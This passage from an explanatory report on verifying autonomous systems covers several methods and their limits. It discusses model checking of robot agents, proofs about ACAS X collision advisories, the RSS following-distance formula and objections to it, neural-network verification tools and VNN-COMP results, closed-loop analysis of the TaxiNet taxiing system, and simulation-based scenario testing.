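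With extra assumptions, a proof about what a robot believes can also establish what will happen. In another example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. The model checker showed that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that the robot will find the person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that its sensors detect a person exactly when one is in the same square, that it is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. Someone who crawls from an unsearched square to a searched one could be missed forever. The advantage of this method is that it lists its assumptions, so a rescue team can see that the one about the person staying still is doubtful.

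The best evidence that the method is useful comes from a satellite controller. Its developers had tested the program in simulation and on physical equipment, with deliberate hardware failures, before anyone tried to verify it. Model checking then exposed cases the program did not handle, such as a report of a newly broken thruster arriving after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, and the team added plans for these cases.

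The same example shows how badly the method scales. Without thruster failures, the checker explored 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of three thrusters could fail, checking one property meant exploring 16,609 states and took well over an hour. To check another property, the team had to limit failures to a single thruster. Computers have improved since 2013, but there is still a trade-off between ease of verification and ease of scaling. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, describes rule-based decision-making as easier to verify and learned components as typically easier to scale up.

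A proof about beliefs can also help after something has gone wrong. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, engineers might prove that a car never speeds unless it has the wrong speed limit or judges speeding the best way to avoid a crash. If the car does speed, investigators have only those two explanations to check.

### ACAS X and its table of advice

The proofs about ACAS X cover physical motion as well as decisions. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration to succeed the one that airliners have carried for decades. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, to descend, not to climb or not to descend, but never to turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

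The version that researchers verified chooses among 16 pieces of advice, or gives none, by consulting a very large table of scores. Its designers produced the table by optimisation, with a heavy penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. It is therefore not a set of rules that an engineer could read and check. (Researchers have also tried neural networks in place of such tables, which need other methods of proof.)

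Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out a safe region for each piece of advice instead of trying to prove the table correct. The region consists of the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", they traced the slowest climb that complies, which is a curve while the aircraft accelerates upward and then a straight line. Because the pilot may climb faster, everything above that path counts as unsafe. An intruder that stays far enough below the path or to the side is in the safe region.

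They then proved the safe regions correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the theorem, gives its form compactly:

*(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol*

*L* means that the aircraft are in the safe region for the current advice. The part in square brackets is a loop. In each repetition, the system either issues new advice, which must pass the test *L*, or keeps the old advice (*skip*). The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and both aircraft move. The star means that the loop can repeat any number of times. If the encounter begins in the safe region and some basic conditions hold (*init*), the aircraft do not collide on any run of the loop. The theorem covers every way the pilot can comply with the advice.

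The assumptions are fairly strict. Neither aircraft turns, and the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. The pilot starts to comply within a set delay and accelerates at or above a set minimum, usually a quarter of gravity. The system has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft.

### What the comparison with the table found

Once the safe regions were proved, the team used a computer to compare the table's advice with them at 648.6 billion points. It found about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points), assuming that pilots react after 3 seconds. In these cases, the table's advice failed the safety condition although other advice would have met it.

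In one counterexample where the pilot reacts immediately, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they cross altitudes before they meet and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and after 22 seconds the aircraft pass 67 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began improving how the system makes that estimate.

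The points are not weighted by how often aircraft are in those positions, so the 97.7% and the remaining 2.3% do not measure how often ACAS X is safe or fails in flight. The 2.3% also includes points where no available advice met the condition, for instance because the aircraft were already too close. The theorem assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever, while the real system can correct its advice a few seconds later.

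Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) addressed this last problem in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* by changing the specification so that advice passed if later advice could still make the encounter safe. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. Most of the original counterexamples had therefore arisen because the first specification was too strict, not because the system was dangerous. The remaining ones are more worrying because they may include situations that no later advice can correct.

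The 2016 paper also calls the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In flight, ACAS X calculates scores for positions between the table's points, and the team had no guarantee about those scores. The Federal Aviation Administration's developers had independently found one of the faults by simulation. The proof is still valuable because it replaced predictions of infinitely many flight paths with a quick calculation at each point, but it covers only the safe regions, not the whole product.

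A more realistic model of the intruder requires a different kind of theorem. The behaviour of both crews mattered in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which followed conflicting advice from the older system and air traffic control. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats an encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre, even in unhelpful ways. It limits how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy can escape a more agile intruder. It proves that under these limits the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids the collision. This theorem covers much more varied intruders than the earlier one, but it gives the pilot a weaker guarantee, because the pilot has to choose a suitable manoeuvre and not just any that complies with the system's advice.

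### A safe following distance for cars

The best-known attempt to prove that self-driving cars are safe is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can rule out every accident. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it swerve into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, by turning the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas.

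The simplest formula gives the minimum gap to the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as possible while the rear car is still accelerating. After a reaction time, the rear car brakes too, perhaps less strongly. The gap has to cover the difference between their stopping distances:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*𝒻² / 2*b*𝒻

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the reaction time, and *a* is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car will brake at *b*ᵣ or harder, and the front car will brake no harder than *b*𝒻.

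Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*ᵣ is 4 m/s² and *b*𝒻 is 8 m/s². During the reaction time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21² / 8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16, or 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, which is about 40 metres.

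Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The reaction time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m |

A car might keep the 40-metre gap but have worn brakes that manage only 2 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops, the rear car hits it at almost 15 metres per second, or about 53 kilometres an hour. The rear car's software applied the formula correctly, but the value it used for *b*ᵣ was too high for the worn brakes.

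The formula also needs a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too small. During the reaction time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a*, and after that it must brake at *b*ᵣ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The rear car sets off with a safe gap. The gap would have to become unsafe before any collision, and the car begins its response at that moment. The definition of the safe gap ensures that the car then either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting the front car, and the argument repeats from there. The proof therefore holds for a drive of any length, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed.

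### The objections to the distance rule

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can allow too small a gap, because it compares only where the cars come to rest and they can collide before that. For example, a rear car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², while a front car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at only 4 m/s². If the reaction time is zero, for simplicity, the stopping distances are 56.25 and 50 metres, so the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres. With that gap, the rear car would hit the front one after about 0.7 seconds, long before either had stopped.

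The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front car, which is true in the first example but not in this one. For the missing case, Koopman and colleagues add a formula that finds the smallest gap during braking. The mistake is easy to fix, but people who checked the published proof by hand had missed it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since taken a more rigorous approach by writing the rule in KeYmaera X, a newer version of the prover used for ACAS X, and proving that cars driving in line do not collide. A computer-checked proof has to state a condition like the one about braking strength, because the proof fails without it.

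Koopman and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer, because it concerns the numbers that go into the formula. Braking depends on the tyres, the road surface, the slope and the bend, and on whether the brakes are hot, wet or worn. These conditions can change during a stop. The rear car can't detect whether the driver in front has fitted better brakes. Its sensors make errors, and there is always some chance that a run of bad readings will cause a crash. Engineers could assume the worst case for every value, but a car that always kept the gap needed on an icy hill would be useless on a dry, flat road.

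Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly anticipated this. They accept that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed, and they want regulators to set reasonable values for the assumed braking, with different ones for rain, ice and snow. This is a sensible way to assign blame, since a driver who allowed for reasonable behaviour has taken care. It is less reassuring to passengers, who can be hurt in a crash no matter who is to blame.

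Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "dry, flat, straight road", each with its own limits. Inside each small domain the proof is exact, and the only uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which domain it is in. Their paper came from a joint project to check and improve RSS, and co-author Weast worked for Intel, which was using RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye. This makes the paper the closest thing to a reply from RSS's supporters. The proposal makes the gaps easier to manage, but a car that mistakes black ice for a wet road will still use limits proved for the wrong conditions.

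### Proving the programmed parts and assuming the rest

Most autonomous systems recognise objects with learned components, and nobody can yet write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. In relative verification, engineers set this problem aside by assuming that the learned components are correct, then prove that the programmed components are correct under that assumption.

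For a car, the assumption might be that the neural network detects every vehicle within 100 metres and locates it to within half a metre. The engineers add half a metre to the following distance and prove that the programmed controller then avoids rear-end collisions. They can focus their tests on whether the network meets the assumption, which is a more precise question than whether the whole car is safe.

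The cruise-control agent is close to this pattern. Loos and colleagues had already used KeYmaera to prove that cars avoid collisions if they accelerate only when a certain distance condition holds. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two results imply that the car avoids collisions if the agent's belief is always correct and the car moves as Loos's model describes. Dennis and colleagues state the correctness of the belief as an assumption. An ordinary calculation produced the belief in their system, but in a driverless car it would depend on a learned component.

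Every such assumption sometimes fails, so engineers want to know how often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. If each system misses one object in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same object only once in 100 million. But fog or an unusual vehicle can make both systems fail together, and then the true rate is much higher. Proving the programmed parts is still worthwhile because it removes one source of accidents and shows where the rest must come from, but it shouldn't be reported as proof that the car is safe.

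### When AI systems write the proofs

Until recently, the work of writing proofs was a good reason to avoid these methods. The ACAS X team wrote many of the proof steps by hand and spent most of their effort simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became able to write long proofs, mostly in mathematics, in languages that a computer can check. These systems do not have to be reliable, because a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects wrong proofs.

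This should make formal verification of controllers and agent programs much less work. An AI system might find the constant quantity in the robot-and-wall example, or redo the ACAS X proof whenever the designers change an assumption. It will help less with model checking, where the difficulty comes from the number of states rather than a shortage of ideas.

These cases suggest that writing specifications would then become the main bottleneck. The ACAS X team discovered that their first definition of safe advice was too strict by comparing it with the real system, and a faster prover would not have revealed this. A proof also cannot show how worn a car's brakes are. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for catching space debris, for which engineers had written 20 formal requirements. Some requirements had seemed satisfactory in simulation, but physical tests exposed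 gaps between them and what the hardware could do.

AI systems can also draft specifications, but the checking program gives much less protection against mistakes in them. If a draft contains contradictory assumptions, for example that the front car is both moving and stationary, any conclusion follows from them and the proof will pass. A specification can also be consistent but too weak, such as a rule that a car can satisfy by staying parked. Somebody who understands braking, aircraft or care homes still has to read the assumptions and decide whether they describe the real world. That was already the hardest part when people wrote the proofs themselves, and there will be more assumptions to read as proofs become easier to produce.

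## Mathematical proof about neural networks

Proofs about controllers usually assume that the learned components work correctly. Researchers have also tried to prove things about the learned components themselves. They start with a trained network *N*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of permitted outputs *Y*, and try to prove:

*For every x in X, N(x) is in Y.*

For a network that steers a car, *X* might contain every position within half a metre of the lane's centre, and *Y* every steering angle below 10 degrees. Verification tools look for a counterexample, and showing that none exists is a proof.

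Each neuron in a network multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. This research usually uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Most of the difficulty of verifying a network comes from the ReLUs, because without them the whole network would be a single linear formula that is easy to check.

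### Bounds, relaxation and case splitting

A very small network shows how the main methods work. It has one input, *x*, which lies between −1 and 1:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The two neurons always have the same value, so *y* is always zero. A person can see this at once, but a tool has to derive it.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, calculates a lower and upper limit on each neuron's value. Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference, *y*, must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These limits are correct but much too loose. *h*₁ cannot be 1 while *h*₂ is 0, because both depend on the same *x*, and the method ignores that connection. In a deep network, the limits usually get looser with each layer.

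Linear relaxation keeps part of the connection by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never above (*x* + 1)/2 and never below *x*/2. Using the upper line for *h*₁ and the lower line for *h*₂ gives:

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = 1/2

Swapping the lines gives *y* ≥ −1/2, so the range is half as wide. Any lower line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 would be valid, but a slope of 0 only gives *y* ≤ 1, the same bound the intervals gave. The best tools therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

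Case splitting removes the remaining looseness in the bounds. If *x* is zero or more, both ReLUs leave it unchanged, and *y* = *x* − *x* = 0. If *x* is negative, both ReLUs output zero, and *y* = 0 − 0 = 0. This proves that *y* is exactly zero, but the tool has to keep the symbol *x*, because interval bounds on the positive half would still put *y* between −1 and 1.

The amount of this work needed depends on the property. Relaxation is enough to prove that *y* stays below 0.6, but proving that it stays below 0.1 requires a split. A network may satisfy a property even when the bounds are too loose to prove it, so the tool must either tighten the bounds or stop without an answer.

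Splitting can take a very long time because every ReLU can be on or off. Ten of them have 1,024 combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, just as *h*₁ cannot be on while *h*₂ is off, but the tool has to compute which ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete. It showed how to take a problem known to be hard, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and turn any instance of it into a question about a network with ReLUs. A method that always answered such questions quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

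Practical tools avoid most of the splits by combining the methods in a procedure called branch and bound. The tool first calculates bounds for the whole input set and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by treating an undecided ReLU as on in one part and off in the other or by dividing the input range, and calculates new bounds for each part. The new bounds are tighter and often determine whether other ReLUs are on or off. For example, if a ReLU's input must lie between 0.2 and 3, that ReLU is always on and needs no split. The tool continues until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

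### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

In 2017, dedicated tools could only verify networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues wanted to check much larger ones from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. Developers had therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

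Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. There are 45 networks because each covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

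Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear conditions. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that break the ReLU's rule. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. The team found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

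The team then checked ten properties that mattered for the aircraft. The results for six of them illustrate the effort involved.

| Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties): never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
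| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample Reluplex found was a real fault, because the network's advice for that input differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues reported that the developers would retrain the network. Reluplex was more useful for the properties it proved, because the developers' 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out faults between the tested points.

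Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder was distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so one that had just advised a turn might advise it again. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable, which means that the fault was in the specification rather than the networks.

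Proving these properties does not prove that the aircraft will not collide. Even a network that reproduced its table perfectly would also reproduce the table's mistakes. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X, so that engineers could check whether following a network's advice keeps the aircraft apart.

### What the tools could solve by 2026

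Since 2020, developers of verification tools have compared them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

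The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Its results on six benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per question | Proved | Disproved | Share solved |
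|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 100% |

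Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including those Reluplex had failed to solve, and solved many of them in a few seconds. This is major progress in nine years, even allowing for faster hardware.

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every question about VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but fewer than two-thirds of the questions about the smallest image networks. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more complicated functions than ReLUs. Their benchmark's designers had already reduced them to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

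The shares also do not predict how often a tool would succeed on a car's network, because the designers choose the questions. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that a basic method could already verify. The traffic-sign result is more worrying for driving. The winner did not prove the network's answer safe from small image changes in any of the 45 questions, and in 36 of them it found a small change that altered the answer.

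Networks trained to be easier to verify usually make more mistakes. One benchmark includes image classifiers trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. The better of two networks was correct and provably robust on 35% of test images when each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. It classified only 57% of unchanged images correctly, which is too inaccurate for a car to rely on, whatever has been proved about the network.

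The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while no other tool proved more than 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples, which makes a false proof hard to detect. ACT's proofs may be correct, but ten of its answers on other benchmarks counted as incorrect.

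Rounding is another source of error, because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer running the network rounds every result. Near the edge of the permitted set, a property that holds for the mathematical network may therefore fail in the program. Katz and colleagues said in 2017 that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct answers.

Unlike theorem provers, the tools in VNN-COMP do not yet have to produce proofs that others can check, though the organisers eventually want to require this. Such proofs matter more now that AI can write the tools. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it came second. It solved 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. That is strong evidence of quality, but with checkable proofs, users would not have to trust the tool or its author.

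### Robustness and the pedestrian problem

Many of the competition's questions about images concern local robustness. Katz and colleagues define a network as *δ*-locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from those of *x* by at most *δ*. They tested one ACAS Xu network at five points. At the first, it was robust for *δ* = 0.025 but not for 0.05. Larger regions also took longer to check. At the fifth point, the proof took 6 seconds for *δ* = 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

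A tool might prove that a car's network still reports a pedestrian when every pixel in a photograph becomes slightly lighter or darker. This is useful because an attacker or a noisy camera might produce such changes, but it falls far short of proving that the network detects every pedestrian.

One reason is that the proof covers only images very close to the original photograph. If the pedestrian takes one step or opens an umbrella, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, and the new image lies far outside the proved region. Even a million such proofs would leave most images of pedestrians uncovered.

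Robustness also does not imply correctness. A network that labels every image "empty road" is robust, because no change to the image affects the label. Benchmark designers therefore start from images that the network classifies correctly, but someone must first have labelled each image. To prove that the network detects every pedestrian, engineers would need a definition of *X* that included every possible image of a pedestrian and nothing else. Nobody has such a definition, and a program that could decide which images belonged in *X* would already be the pedestrian detector they wanted.

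Some benchmarks use more realistic changes. One moves the camera instead of altering pixels independently. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 questions, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forward or back. Another uses a simplified object detector and requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep identifying the same object. This task is closer to what a car needs, but the images are only 52 pixels square and the changes to known examples are still small.

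*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) explains the mismatch by noting that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they move over time, not pixels. A failure of robustness may be harmless. If a network misses a pedestrian in one image but detects her in the next, the car may still have enough time to stop. To find out whether it does, engineers have to analyse the closed loop.

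### An aircraft that steers by camera

The best-studied example of such a loop is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet receives a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image. Two research groups have tried to prove properties of the aircraft's path, and they handle the camera very differently.

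Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, leave the images out of the proof. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the aircraft's true position, and counted how often it confused one position with another. Their results for the aircraft's heading, which they divided into three states, were:

| True state | Network reports 0 | Network reports 1 | Network reports 2 |
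|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the model, these percentages replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a reported state at random, using the percentages in the row for the aircraft's true state. The controller steers according to the reported state, and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the next true state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the chance that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

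The method works for a network of any size, because the model grows only with the number of states. It also accounts for the aircraft's chance to recover. One wrong reading may do little harm if the next image is read correctly, even for a network that misreads almost a third of the images in state 0.

The method is most vulnerable in its assumption that the error at each step is independent of the last. Under that assumption, if the aircraft stayed in state 2, the chance of reading it as state 0 three times in a row would be 0.377³, or about 5%. But a shadow across the line may still be there in the next image. If it causes the same mistake every time, the chance could be as high as 38%.

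Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that those conditions will not change. They can calculate a confidence interval to account for the limited number of images, but this does not help if the images come from the wrong conditions. The model also treats errors in position and heading as unrelated.

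A change in lighting can break the assumption about conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) compares TaxiNet's errors on bright and dark images. For one combination of position and heading, the network was right on 475 bright images and mistook 39 for a particular other state. It was right on 125 dark images and made the same mistake on 765. A failure probability calculated from the bright images would therefore not apply in dark conditions. Separate tables for bright and dark conditions help, but this approach only works for conditions that someone has thought of and collected images of.

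The other approach keeps the images but restricts which ones can occur. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains a second network, a generator, to produce pictures of the taxiway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, and two numbers that represent all other variation in the picture. Joining the generator to the controller produces a single network with four inputs. The controller alone has 128, one for each pixel.

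Four inputs are few enough for bound propagation and case splitting to work well. The tool divides the possible positions and headings into small cells and calculates, for each cell, the full range of steering commands that the generated pictures could cause. A model of the aircraft's motion then gives every cell the aircraft could reach next, and repeating this shows everywhere it could go. Unlike the error-rate method, this one does not assume that mistakes are independent, because it allows for the worst generated picture at every step.

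The proof instead assumes that the generator can produce every picture the camera might take. A generator trained only on clean, dry taxiways may never produce snow or a parked truck, and the proof then does not cover them. The researchers also had to simplify the pictures. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that they shrank colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, which reduced each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The proof is therefore about an imitation of a model of the camera, and each replacement may have removed something that matters on a real taxiway.

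Tools can now handle larger generators. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, and the two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. The pictures are still at most 64 pixels square, and faster tools provide no evidence that a generator's pictures are realistic.

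### Whether the proofs reach the whole system

In 2026, Sifakis argued that AI provides the building blocks of intelligent systems but not the engineering principles for designing them reliably. A network's behaviour comes from millions of parameters instead of explicit rules, so engineers cannot easily work out what a property of the network implies for the system around it. Applied to the work described here, his argument implies that proofs about networks do not establish the properties that matter for a whole system. Zheng and colleagues similarly hold that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only if engineers connect it to the system's requirements.

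The objection is right about local robustness. Sifakis distinguishes goals a system must maintain continuously, such as avoiding collisions, from goals it completes, such as parking. A proof of local robustness covers a single pass through the network, so it cannot show that a system meets either kind of goal.

The TaxiNet studies answer part of the objection by showing that proofs about networks can cover the whole system. They concern the aircraft's movement over time, and "the aircraft never leaves the taxiway" is a property of the whole system that a pilot would care about. Similar proofs exist for controllers that receive measurements instead of images. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns the stability of a small simulated drone, and the two best tools settled all 80 of its questions.

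So far, such proofs cover only very simple systems. The taxiing aircraft has one task and no other traffic, and two numbers describe its situation. A proof about driving on a city street would need a table of errors, or a generator, that covered every arrangement of people and vehicles. Păsăreanu and colleagues' two safety properties also don't require the aircraft to complete its task, so an aircraft that never moved would satisfy both.

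This evidence is also far too limited to establish the failure rates that Sifakis demands, around one per hundred million hours. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour, more than three times as many as the whole TaxiNet dataset. An accident usually takes several bad readings in a row, so the network does not have to be that reliable. But the calculation then depends on how often errors occur together, and the model assumes that they are independent.

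Large modern networks probably need a different approach. Zheng and colleagues expect direct verification to be difficult for the very large models that vehicles and robots increasingly use. They want developers to specify what each learned component guarantees and under which conditions, and to concentrate formal proof on the parts that can be specified. This is close to relative verification, except that a guarantee may include uncertainty, such as a stated failure rate, instead of assuming that the component is always right.

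## Simulation and scenario testing

A complete driving system on a city street is still too complex to verify by mathematical proof, so engineers test it, mostly in simulation. As Sifakis and Harel describe it, the usual set-up has three parts. A simulator contains a map and models of the vehicles and people on it. A scenario generator sets the starting positions and controls what the other road users do. A monitor checks each run against a specification, such as a speed limit near pedestrians, and reports any violation.

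The simulator works in short cycles. In each one, it sends information about the surroundings to the driving software, receives braking and steering commands, and calculates where everything will be a moment later. The software therefore has to deal with the results of its own actions.

A scenario is a description of a situation with adjustable parameters. For example, "another car cuts in ahead and brakes" is a scenario, and it becomes a test case once a tester chooses the distances and speeds.

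### Searching for a collision

Suppose the car under test is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when another car cuts in. The tester can adjust the gap between the cars at that moment, the other car's speed, and how hard the other car brakes after cutting in. The score for each run is the smallest distance between the two cars, so a score of zero means a collision. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the car under test always reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s².

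| Gap at cut-in | Other car's speed | Other car's braking | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 22 m/s | None | 26.3 m |
| 30 m | 22 m/s | 4 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| 20 m | 22 m/s | 4 m/s² | 2.8 m |
| 20 m | 21 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0 m (collision) |

The search starts from a harmless case, changes one number at a time and keeps the changes that lower the score. A real search would take more than four runs, because some changes raise the score, but far fewer than the million needed to try 100 values of each parameter. It needs fewer runs because the score measures how close each safe run came to failure. If the result were only "pass" or "fail", the first three runs would look the same, and there would be no basis for choosing which changes to keep.

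A search can still miss a collision. It may get stuck at a near miss, where every small change to the scenario makes the run safer, even though a very different scenario would produce a collision. Repeating the search from several starting points helps, but failing to find a collision is weak evidence that none exists.

It can also find collisions that no driver could avoid, for example when a car cuts in two metres ahead and brakes hard. The collision in the table was avoidable, because a car that braked at 8 m/s² after the same delay would have kept a distance of 6 metres. To judge whether a collision was avoidable, the tester has to know what the car can physically do.

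### Importance sampling

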